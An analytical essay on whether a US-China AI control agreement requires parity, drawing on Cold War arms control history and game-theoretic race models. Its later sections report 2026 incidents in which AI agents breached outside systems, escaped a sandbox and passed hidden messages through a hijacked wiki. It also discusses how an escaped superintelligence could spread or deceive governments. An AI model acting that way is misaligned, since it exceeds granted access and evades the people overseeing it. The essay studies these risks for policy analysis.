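In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium mines onward, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy its bombs before the two sides settled the controls. Fear of the new weapon was widespread, and Baruch had told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead", but neither side would go first. Moscow abstained in the vote that December and tested its own bomb in 1949. This is the best example for the parity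 view, although Stalin had already ordered a bomb and might have kept foreign inspectors out even if the two countries had been equally armed.

The best evidence against this view comes from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union reached two agreements even though the United States had nearly seven times as many warheads. The Cuban missile crisis the previous October had brought them close to war, while messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The public had also become alarmed about fallout, the radioactive debris from nuclear tests, after scientists found strontium from it in milk and children's teeth. In August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

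But neither agreement took away the Soviet Union's chance to catch up. The hotline put no limits on weapons. The test ban moved the explosions underground, where each country tested more bombs than it had before the treaty. A ban on underground tests failed because Moscow would allow two or three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The United States, which was ahead, also had a selfish reason to sign. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty would prolong America's technological superiority. China, which had no bomb yet, called the treaty a fraud and tested its first weapon in 1964, though fallout was as dangerous for Chinese children as for any others.

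In January 1964 President Johnson offered a verified freeze on the number of long-range missiles and bombers. Moscow turned it down because a freeze would have preserved America's enormous lead. This is evidence against the view that superiority brings the weaker side to accept limits. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American that the United States could never do that to his country again. The Soviet stockpile more than tripled between 1963 and 1972.

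In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other about accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. The United States still had twice as many warheads, but this is weaker evidence than it looks against the view that such deals require parity. The Soviet Union had already overtaken America in land-based intercontinental missiles, and the agreement came out of the same talks that produced SALT I, the first limit on the two countries' long-range missiles.

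SALT I froze land-based missile launchers in May 1972 at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The Americans could accept the smaller number because they had more bombers, which the agreement left out, and because they were putting several warheads on each missile. The "rough equality" of 1972 therefore meant that each side accepted the other's lead in some weapons. Congress still disliked the unequal numbers, and at Senator Henry Jackson's urging it asked that any later treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

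The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed the same day, limited each side to two defensive sites. It is the best Cold War example of negotiation from strength. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had rejected limits on missile defence in 1967, but Moscow became keen on limits once America was building a more advanced system of its own. However, Washington was giving up a system that the Senate had barely approved and that an attacker could overwhelm by adding warheads.

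### Two hard cases

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows that weak states will accept inequality when a stronger ally protects them. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members, so most of the world accepted permanent inferiority in the most important weapon. Many of the countries that mattered most, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection, and the treaty promised members help with civilian nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel, which felt they could not rely on anyone else, never signed. China stayed out until 1992, long after building its own arsenal. China has no such ally in AI, so the treaty doesn't refute the view that agreement requires parity.

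The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons without providing for inspectors. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, partly because they added little to a huge nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, said he had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The Soviet programme continued even after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people.

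The closest Cold War parallel to losing control of AI is biological weapons, which can infect the people who make them. The United States, which was ahead, gave them up for its own reasons, while the Soviet Union kept developing them even after they had killed Soviet citizens. Both sides of the argument can cite this example.

### Does one pattern hold?

While the United States was far ahead, shared danger led the superpowers to set up communication links and limit the side effects of their main weapons, but they seem to have needed rough equality before they would limit the weapons themselves. The clearest evidence is that Moscow refused a freeze in 1964 and accepted one in 1972.

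But in those eight years the Soviet Union also became able to destroy the United States even after a first strike, so the two countries were mutually vulnerable as well as roughly equal. By then satellites could also count missile silos, so each side could check a limit without letting inspectors in. Parity, mutual vulnerability or satellite verification could each explain SALT I. The explanation matters for AI because China might reach parity and still be unable to reassure Washington if no satellite could see what its data centres were doing.

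The pattern has exceptions. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967, when the United States had almost four times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Neither country had put any there or much wanted to, so the ban required little of either. In 1922 Japan accepted three-fifths of the battleship tonnage that Britain and the United States allowed themselves. It could not outbuild them, and it abandoned the arrangement at the end of 1936. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to destroy 1,846 medium-range missiles and the United States 846. Both ended with none, so an agreement can begin with unequal forces if it leaves them equal.

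A ban on superintelligence would also leave both countries with none. Nobody has superintelligence, just as nobody has nuclear weapons in orbit, but both governments might want it very much, and in that respect it looks more like the missiles of 1964.

### Where AI breaks the pattern

The test ban succeeded because governments could prevent most fallout by testing underground while keeping their bombs. The danger of superintelligence can't be separated from its power in this way, because the abilities that would make it valuable would also make it hard to control. Limits strict enough to make it much safer would also make it less powerful, so an agreement to reduce the danger would also have to limit the weapon. If the Cold War pattern holds, such an agreement would have to wait for parity.

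Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, points out that the Cold War rivals cooperated where both expected a disaster to hurt them. He thinks the safety of the most advanced AI is the nearest equivalent today. He also warns that many dangerous uses of this AI, such as finding unknown flaws in an enemy's software, have military or intelligence value, and that neither government is likely to give them up.

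Some separation is possible. In 2024 the two governments agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which required neither to give up anything it wanted. The closest AI equivalent to moving nuclear tests underground would be a ban on fully automated AI research, under which laboratories could keep improving their systems but people would have to direct each step. The comparison fails because testing underground was a nuisance, while automated research may be the fastest route to better AI. A country a few months ahead would hesitate to give it up.

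But the danger of losing control can't be separated from superintelligence itself, and this also helps the argument from shared danger. Once nuclear tests had moved underground, fear of fallout gave Washington no reason to want fewer warheads. A government that feared losing control of superintelligence would have its own reason not to build one, however far behind its rival was. No leading country in the Cold War had such a reason to give up its main weapon, so the failures of 1946 and 1964 are poor evidence of what a leading country with this fear would offer, though better evidence of what the country behind would accept. China would have to fear a Chinese superintelligence as well as an American one, or it would keep building, as the Soviet Union did.

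### McGuire, Remler and *Before parity*

McGuire says that American and Russian nuclear negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban crisis gave them a visceral sense of what could go wrong, and that Chinese leaders have never had such an experience. He considers waiting for an AI equivalent and rejects this as a gamble on a disaster terrible enough to have the same effect. But if fright changed minds in 1963, his own plan has little precedent, because America's enormous lead had not produced an agreement before the crisis. The lead may have helped afterwards, though the historical record is not enough to tell.

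In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published on the day Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he thought a deal extremely unlikely for now, though Washington could make a later one more likely. According to VOA, he later told a panel that the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still thought talks were worthwhile because they could help each government understand the risks.

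Daniel Remler, a former State Department official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepts that the Chinese Communist Party would hate an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule. But he told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would want a negotiated solution, especially from "a perceived position of disadvantage". A government can respond to a danger at home by regulating its own companies, without giving its rival a say. This objection is stronger than the claim that Beijing is insincere, because it holds even if the fear is real.

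Remler is open to some agreements. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), he and Jacob Stokes recommend talks on narrower dangers, such as a collision between American and Chinese autonomous drone ships. They think the United States can enter such talks confident in its position. Like the hotline, the talks would aim to prevent accidents without limiting either side's technology very much.

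In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) also argues that Washington should judge Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far behind American ones they are, because a system that could run a hacking campaign by itself would threaten Americans even if an American system were better. By that reasoning, China could become dangerous enough to be worth bargaining with well before it caught up. Strength on both sides would then mean that each could do serious harm, which is closer to mutual vulnerability than to parity.

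*Before parity* makes the strictest claim of the three, but it still recommends steps to take before China catches up. The essay was prompted by Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave access only to selected institutions. It proposes that developers observe a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model crosses a defined threshold, and that Beijing promise the same in case a Chinese model ever takes the lead. It also proposes letting some important Chinese firms check their software with Mythos under the supervision of Anthropic's engineers.

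A rule requiring a delay before release would let the leading country keep its lead and the other keep trying to catch up, so it resembles the bargains of 1963. It works for hacking because defenders can use the delay to repair their software. It would do nothing about a system that escaped while its makers were still testing it.

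## How much fear it takes to offset a capability gap

A capability gap makes an agreement harder to reach, while fear of losing control of AI makes one easier. Whether the fear can offset the gap depends partly on how large each is. The game that Katzke and Futerman describe can't be used to settle this because it doesn't include a capability gap.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a capability gap together with a shared harm from losing control of AI, and conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. But the model is small enough to recompute by hand, and its formulas follow from its assumptions.

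### What the model contains

Two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to race to superintelligence or to pause. The value of each choice depends on five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Main setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Δ** | Capability gap between leader and laggard | 0 at parity, rising with the lead |
| ***W*** | Winner's advantage, from 0 to 1 (the loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*) | 1, so the winner takes all |
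| ***C*** | Cost of losing control, where a safe win is worth 1 | Varies |
| **σ** | Uncertainty about who will win | 0.1 |
| ***s*** | Chance that a state keeps control of what it builds | 1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races |

The 15 per cent risk from racing is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome this bad. The median forecast for extinction is closer to 5 per cent. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it, so σ measures how much luck matters.

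If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap. This is 50 per cent at parity and 88 per cent at a gap of 0.2. A state that races while its rival pauses gains as much speed as it gives up in safety, and that speed is worth 0.15 of capability. At a gap of 0.2, a laggard that races alone shrinks the gap to 0.05 and raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

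The model gives no way to convert the gap into months. But if China is seven months behind, a gap of 0.2 would mean that it could make up a little over five of those months by racing while the United States paused.

Each state's expected payoff is:

(chance of winning) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (chance of losing) × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*]

Here *s* is the state's own safety and *s*′ is its rival's. A win is worth 1 if the state keeps control and −*C* if it doesn't. A loss is worth 1 − *W* if the rival keeps control and −*C* if it doesn't. The second −*C* represents shared exposure, since a state is harmed as much by its rival's failure as by its own.

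### Why the laggard has to fear more

Suppose two equal states have agreed to pause and one of them considers cheating. Racing alone would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, which adds 0.32 to its expected payoff if the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. But 15 per cent of its wins, or about 12 per cent of all outcomes, would end in a loss of control, with a payoff of −*C* instead of 1. This would reduce its expected payoff by about 0.12 × (1 + *C*), which exceeds the gain once *C* passes about 1.6.

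Roussel and colleagues call this the cooperation threshold, the value of *C* above which a state prefers to pause as long as its rival does. In general it is:

*C* = [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

With the main settings, each side's threshold for *C* reduces to 5.18 times its rival's chance of winning, minus 1. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning, so the leader's threshold is below zero and the leader prefers a mutual pause at any *C*. The leader has an 88 per cent chance, so the laggard's threshold is about 3.6.

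By racing alone, the leader would raise its chance of winning only from 88 to 97 per cent, while taking on a nearly 15 per cent risk of losing control. The laggard would triple its chance of winning by racing alone, and because it would still lose more often than not, its racing would add only about a 6 per cent risk of a loss of control. The laggard would gain much more from racing relative to the risk, so it has to fear a loss of control more than the leader does before it will stop.

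A *C* of 3.6 means that defeat is 22 per cent as bad as losing control, when both are measured by how much worse they are than victory. At parity, a government would pause even if defeat were 39 per cent as bad.

The laggard's threshold never rises above about 4.2, however wide the gap, because its chance of winning and the danger it creates shrink together. But this assumes that racing is free. At a gap of 0.5, racing alone lifts the laggard's chance of winning from 0.7 to only 2.9 per cent. If the attempt cost as little as 2 per cent of what a safe win is worth, the laggard would stay out whatever it thought of the danger. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe likewise find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a laggard with low capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. So the hardest laggard to satisfy is probably in the middle, far enough behind to dislike the pause but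 close enough for racing to be worth the money.

### Four outcomes

The model also has a threshold for pausing while the rival races. With the main settings, this threshold equals 19.7 times the rival's chance of winning, minus 1. It is higher than the cooperation threshold because a state that pauses alone gives its rival most of the advantage. Together the thresholds produce four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony.

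| Outcome | *C* at parity | *C* at a gap of 0.1 | *C* at a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both race (Preemption)** | Below 1.6 | Below 2.8 | Below 1.4 |
| **Both pause or both race, depending on trust (Trust)** | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never |
| **Only the leader pauses (Subversion)** | Never | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Both pause (Safe Harmony)** | Above 8.9 | Above 4.3 | Above 3.6 |

At parity, a fairly small *C* makes a mutual pause possible, but a mutual race remains stable until *C* is close to 9. Between those values, each state will pause only if it thinks the other is likely enough to pause too. The required probability is about 79 per cent when *C* is 2 and about 31 per cent when *C* is 4. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs imply that one chance in nine is enough, which here would require a *C* of roughly 6.3.

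The trust problem disappears once the gap exceeds about 0.13, because a leader that sufficiently fears losing control will then pause whatever the laggard does. At a *C* of 4, two equal states could still end up racing out of suspicion, while two states separated by a gap of 0.2 would both pause. In this model, equality lowers the fear that a pause requires but raises the trust it requires, whereas supporters of the parity view usually assume that equality makes agreement easier.

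With a wider gap, the danger is that the leader pauses and the laggard uses the chance to overtake it. American opponents of an agreement fear something close to this from China. It could happen without any special bad faith by the laggard, which makes the same calculation as the leader but faces different odds.

### Two governments, two fears

Roussel and colleagues use one value of *C* for both states. They treat it as a fact about the world, though they also say that states act on their perception of it, and they leave differing beliefs to future work. Their payoff function already shows what would happen if the beliefs differed, because a state's own *C* is the only one that appears in its payoff. Each government compares its own fear with its own thresholds, and its rival's fear matters only through what the rival then does. These are some results at a gap of 0.2:

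| Leader's *C* | Laggard's *C* | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 3 | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| **10** | 3 | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| **2** | 4 | Both pause |
| **0.5** | 4 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |

Equal fear is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an agreement. Two governments that both put *C* at 3 will not both pause, but a leader at 2 and a laggard at 4 will both pause. If the laggard's fear falls short, extra fear in the leading country cannot make up for it. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost has been rising, but the opinion polls they cite are mainly of Americans, and at any sizeable gap the laggard's fear determines whether both states pause.

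*C* also measures only how bad a loss of control would be, while fear usually includes how likely it seems. The model fixes that chance at 15 per cent for both sides, but the cooperation threshold depends on the chance multiplied by 1 + *C*. If a planner in Beijing thought that the same burst of speed carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, the laggard's threshold at a gap of 0.2 would rise from 3.6 to 12.7. Two governments could agree on how terrible a loss of control would be and still make opposite choices because one had more faith in its engineers.

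### What else lowers the threshold

The laggard's threshold falls sharply when the winner gains less. At a gap of 0.2, it drops from 3.6 to 2.2 if *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3. At a *W* of about 0.57 it reaches 1.6, the same as at parity when the winner takes all. The leader could therefore offset this gap by promising the laggard a large enough share of the benefits, but it would have to keep that promise after building superintelligence, when nobody could force it to. *W* may already be below 1, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing advocates to overestimate what a winner would get.

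The laggard's threshold also depends on how much luck affects who wins. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers it to about 1.6 at the same gap, because cutting corners does less to improve the odds of winning when luck plays a larger part. Halving σ to 0.05 raises the threshold to 5.2. The fear needed for a pause may therefore grow as superintelligence gets nearer and the way to build it becomes clearer.

The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that in 1939 and 1940 estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the United States was spending heavily on speed and relatively less on safety.

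### A pause that the leader still wins

Unlike an ordinary moratorium, the pause in this model still ends in superintelligence, and the state that builds it always keeps control. At a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time whether both states pause or both race. The leader accepts a pause at any *C* because it gives up only the chance to lengthen its lead. The laggard gets a safer world but will very likely come second, and Beijing would object to a freeze for that reason.

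Suppose instead that under a ban nobody builds superintelligence, that each government values such a world at half a safe win, and that a state that broke the ban alone would be sure to get there first. Breaking it is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so both states should keep to it once *C* passes about 2.3. The capability gap does not affect this threshold, because any laggard with enough time can overtake a leader that has stopped. Compared with the original model, the laggard needs less fear and the leader needs more.

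The leader might value a world without superintelligence more than the laggard would, because it may also be ahead in ordinary AI and would keep that lead. If the leader valued the ban at 0.6 and the laggard at 0.4, their thresholds would be about 1.7 and 3. The burden would still be much less lopsided than under a slowdown, which suggests that a laggard should prefer a ban. But a ban requires the leader to give up a race it expects to win, and the original model does not test whether it would.

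### Getting caught

In a single round, a state that cheats goes unpunished, at least until somebody wins. In the model, both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race at any gap and any *C*, because their chances of winning are the same either way and the race only adds danger. Each is tempted only to race while the other pauses. If the other side could always detect this and start racing at once, nobody would gain by cheating, and the extra fear would be unnecessary.

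Even imperfect detection could make up for some missing fear. With a gap of 0.2, a *C* of 1 for both states is far too low for a pause without inspections. But the laggard would still do better to keep the agreement if it thought there was at least a 46 per cent chance that the leader would discover its project in time and race too. At a *C* of 2, a 22 per cent chance would be enough.

But at a *C* of 2 the leader would not carry out the threat. When *C* is above 1.4, it prefers to keep pausing even if the laggard races, because racing too would raise the risk of losing control from about 6 per cent to 15. A laggard that knew this would have no reason to worry about being caught. Fear of losing control therefore makes the leader easier to bring into an agreement but less able to enforce it. The leader would need a penalty that did not involve racing, such as trade sanctions or sabotage.

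Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, look at repetition directly, but for two equally capable countries. Each develops AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*, and if either accelerates, both lose *c*. Mutual restraint is stable when *c* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *x* is the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one. If the accelerating country wins 82 per cent of the time, as at parity in the model of Roussel and colleagues, *c* must exceed 0.32 of the first mover's advantage, *A* − *B*. A cheat also gains 0.32 in that model, so the two models agree on when equal rivals can both hold back.

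The two models differ about what happens once the rival has started racing. In the RAND model, a country then suffers *c* whatever it does, so it may as well race. A mutual race therefore remains stable however large *c* is, and the countries still need to trust each other however afraid they are. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a careful country can reduce the danger by winning, which is why a frightened leader may pause alone. Their assumption looks more reasonable when one country is well ahead, and the RAND assumption when the careful country would probably lose.

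When Abraham and colleagues let the game run for many rounds, restraint also depends on what countries earn before AGI arrives. Suppose *c* is only 0.1, too little to sustain restraint in a single round. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in each round, restraint is still stable as long as careful development earns about 0.024 more per round than racing alone, on a scale where the first mover's advantage is 1. If the chance is one in two, the margin must be about 0.22. So restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Careful development may not earn more, since a company that releases better models sooner can usually charge for them.

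The RAND team also considers an agreement under which both countries would accelerate permanently if either one cheated. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, and Abraham and colleagues stress that cooperation would need ways to verify it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms that face a common risk of disaster. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals do, but firms that cannot monitor one another well end up in a war of attrition. Root (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks that accumulate during development could create conditions for cooperation.

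### Cheating a little

A government that agrees to pause can also violate the agreement in small ways without abandoning it. Roussel and colleagues allow only a full pause or a full race, arguing that governments tend to make coarse choices. But small violations are harder to deter by fear, because the first bit of speed brings more benefit than the last. If the laggard at a gap of 0.2 accepted a 1 per cent risk in exchange for a correspondingly small gain in speed, its threshold would be 7.4 instead of 3.6.

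Such cheating would do less harm, so a pause with some cheating may still be far better than a race. But the finding that two suspicious states have two stable outcomes depends on each state's choice being all-or-nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues use nearly the same contest but let each state choose any level of safety, and they find only one stable outcome when both states know each other's capabilities. In their model, distrust alone cannot move two governments from a pause to a race. The outcome depends on how intense the rivalry is and how close the two states are in capability.

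### Does a wider gap make things worse?

The oldest of these models differs from Roussel and colleagues' on the direction of the effect. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the team with the highest score wins, with no element of luck. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by "enmity", up to a maximum of 1. Enmity is how much worse a rival's success is than one's own, as a fraction of how much worse a disaster is.

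For instance, at a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The laggard could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it a 20 per cent chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader has a 40 per cent chance of success, and the laggard values the leader's success half as much as its own. The two options are therefore equally good for the laggard, and it has no reason to cut further. At parity the leader has no lead to protect it, and safety falls to zero.

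Enmity, the ratio calculated above as 22 and 39 per cent, equals *W*/(1 + *C*) in the newer model's terms. If the winner takes all, the leader in the older model chooses full safety only if *C* is at least 9 at a gap of 0.1, 4 at a gap of 0.2 and 1 at a gap of 0.5. The leader needs less fear as the gap widens, and at parity no amount is enough. By contrast, the laggard's threshold in the newer model rises with the gap.

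Luck explains the difference. If the more capable state always wins, a state far behind gains nothing by taking risks, and the leader has room to be careful. Luck gives the laggard a chance of winning that can make the risk worth taking. Emery-Xu and colleagues include luck and still find that, when capabilities are public, states become more careful as the gap between them grows. So in these models, a large gap makes the leader more willing to be safe. The claim that the laggard must fear more as it falls further behind is less certain, because it depends on how much luck there is and how little a state gives up by continuing to race.

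### Knowing how far ahead the rival is

All the thresholds above assume that both governments know the size of the gap. Roussel and colleagues expect uncertainty about it to make a moratorium easier to sustain, based on Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that learns it is nearly level with a rival has a strong incentive to cut corners on safety.

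Emery-Xu and colleagues show that public knowledge of capabilities can make a race more or less dangerous. Rivals may discover that they are close and race harder, or that they are far apart and relax. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is, which they call *m* (equivalent to 1/σ). In their main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. Roussel and colleagues plot σ values of 0.1 and 0.2, which correspond to *m* values of 10 and 5, on either side of that threshold. The threshold would change under other assumptions, so it is not a forecast for AI.

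Accurate information about a rival's capability might calm a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also gave Washington accurate information, but it sped up competition by showing that a rival Washington had underestimated was slightly ahead. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

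Inspectors in an AI agreement could produce either reaction, since they might reveal how capable the other side is as well as whether it is keeping its promise. Washington might feel able to slow down if inspectors found that China was two years behind, but might decide that slowing down was too risky if they found that the gap was only two months.

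## Whether losing control would harm leader and laggard alike

Game theorists who model an AI race usually assume both countries suffer the same loss if either loses control of its AI. Whether this is realistic depends on the size of the failure. An escaped superintelligence could destroy both countries, while a smaller failure might badly damage one of them or only embarrass a company.

### Three sizes of failure

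The worst outcome is human extinction or an AI takeover of the world. Leader and laggard would be harmed equally because each would lose everything. The laggard could not protect itself by keeping its own laboratories under control because, as Rendall and colleagues explain, a superintelligence could spread copies of itself over the internet. Even without being hostile, it could kill people by using up resources they need while pursuing an unrelated goal.

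But even if losing control harmed both countries equally, a government that expected to win the race would have more to lose than one that expected its rival to dominate it. If Chinese leaders thought that an obedient American superintelligence would end their country's independence anyway, China would have less to lose from an escaped one than the United States would. A takeover might also begin by favouring one side. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagined an escaped system sending its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promising to help them dominate the world. The laggard fits that description better than the leader, and its government might accept and learn too late that the promise was false.

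If losing control of an AI system caused a national disaster, people would eventually stop the system, but only after it had done something like shut down hospitals and power stations across a country. The harm would fall first on the country whose networks the system ran in or depended on. A system that escaped from an American laboratory would start on American computers and find most of the machines it could use there, since the United States has far more AI computing power than China. China might suffer too, through trade or because its computers run some of the same software, but probably later and less.

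A disaster confined to one country could still harm the other by starting a war. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche thinks it unclear how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. If American agents cut off the power to a Chinese city, Beijing might retaliate, and Americans would then suffer from a failure whose direct harm was all in China. This mutual vulnerability gives both governments a reason to have a hotline, but much less reason to limit their AI.

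The smallest failure is a contained incident, which harms whoever the system attacks and hardly anyone else.

A government that fears losing control of AI has to weigh disasters of different sizes together. Suppose a loss of control in an American laboratory has a 9 per cent chance of causing a national disaster and a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that extinction counts as a harm of 1,000 to each country, and the national disaster as 50 to the United States and 5 to China. The expected harm is then 14.5 for the United States and about 10.5 for China. The two are fairly close because extinction accounts for most of both. If the chance of extinction is one in 10,000 instead, the expected harms fall to 4.6 and 0.55. An official in Beijing who thinks extinction very unlikely can reasonably conclude that a loss of control in America is mainly America's problem.

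### Who was hit in 2026

The argument from shared danger holds only if the largest kind of failure is a real possibility, but all known cases are of the smallest kind.

In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another American company. The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, then told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion. It suspected an autonomous agent but did not know whose until OpenAI told it, according to *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (The Korea Times, 2026).

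In Australia, the victim took much longer to find out. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the intrusion. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the portal held no individual medical records.

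Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also breached outside systems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, outside researchers Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe further cases, in which agents aggressively probed the websites of the White House, several federal departments and five American states. The agents also made crude, unsuccessful attempts to hack a US Department of Education site and Canada's national archive. The researchers found no sign that these agents had obtained anything that was not already public.

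The identified victims of American agents were mostly American, and the others were in friendly countries. This probably reflects the agents' tasks more than it indicates who would suffer from a more dangerous system. The agents went wherever they might find the information they needed, and American companies probably write most of their tasks around English-language sources. A system with goals of its own would choose targets for other reasons.

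None of these incidents was a complete loss of control, because the company could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing. Mediafax reports that after another OpenAI agent got onto the internet on 20 September, the monitoring system flagged it within about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But nobody stopped the run for about two and a half hours. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to calling the Hugging Face attack a case of AI going rogue, because people had chosen to switch off some safeguards and had told the system to look for ways to attack. He is right that people made the attack possible, but OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The incidents are good evidence that a company can lose track of its agents for days or weeks, but much weaker evidence that it could lose the power to shut them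 down.

### Has a case crossed between the two countries?

No known incident has involved an American system harming a Chinese organisation, or the reverse. LaRoche was still treating such a case as hypothetical in mid-November. The closest China has publicly come is commenting on an incident that affected a German programmers' wiki. On 17 September its Ministry of State Security publicised the case, in which agents linked to OpenAI took over the wiki in May and June and used it to pass messages to one another, according to ITHome's *OpenAI相关AI智能体被曝“越界”* (2026). A Chinese victim would have made a better story for the ministry, so its choice of a German one is weak evidence that it had no Chinese case it was willing to reveal.

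The first incident that a major Chinese company acknowledged stayed mostly within China. From 28 September to 8 October, agents run by Tencent repeatedly tried to get information from Amap, a map service owned by its competitor Alibaba, such as which entrances visitors use at parks and zoos. Outside researchers calling themselves Swarmchasers found the activity, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, and most of the 2,818 attempts they recorded failed. Tencent said that it was using the agents to evaluate other developers' models and that its own Hunyuan models were not involved. The agents' one target abroad was a cancer statistics dashboard in the Canadian province of British Columbia, according to TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*.

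The lack of known cases is poor evidence that none has happened. OpenAI had notified dozens of institutions by late September, and Lianhe Zaobao's *OpenAI智能体或曾四处“越界” 侵入政府机构大学等网站* reports that the company expected its review to take several more months. A Chinese victim could still be identified, or may have decided to keep quiet. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) that Chinese laboratories are also "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation".

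### Who creates the risk

Even if a disaster would harm both countries equally, they may not be equally likely to cause it. American companies are racing to build AGI, while the Chinese state encourages companies to use AI across the economy. The Los Angeles Times asks who is responsible for preventing a disaster if only the Americans are trying to cross the dangerous threshold.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control over the next few years, with nine percentage points coming from American laboratories and one from Chinese ones. The danger to both countries would fall to 9 per cent if China stopped alone, but to 1 per cent if the United States did. China therefore has a strong reason to ask for American restraint but little to offer in return. According to the Los Angeles Times, this would fit a familiar pattern in which Beijing pleads that it is behind and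 wins concessions. Washington came to think it had accepted bad terms in this way over China's entry into the World Trade Organization and in talks on hacking under President Obama.

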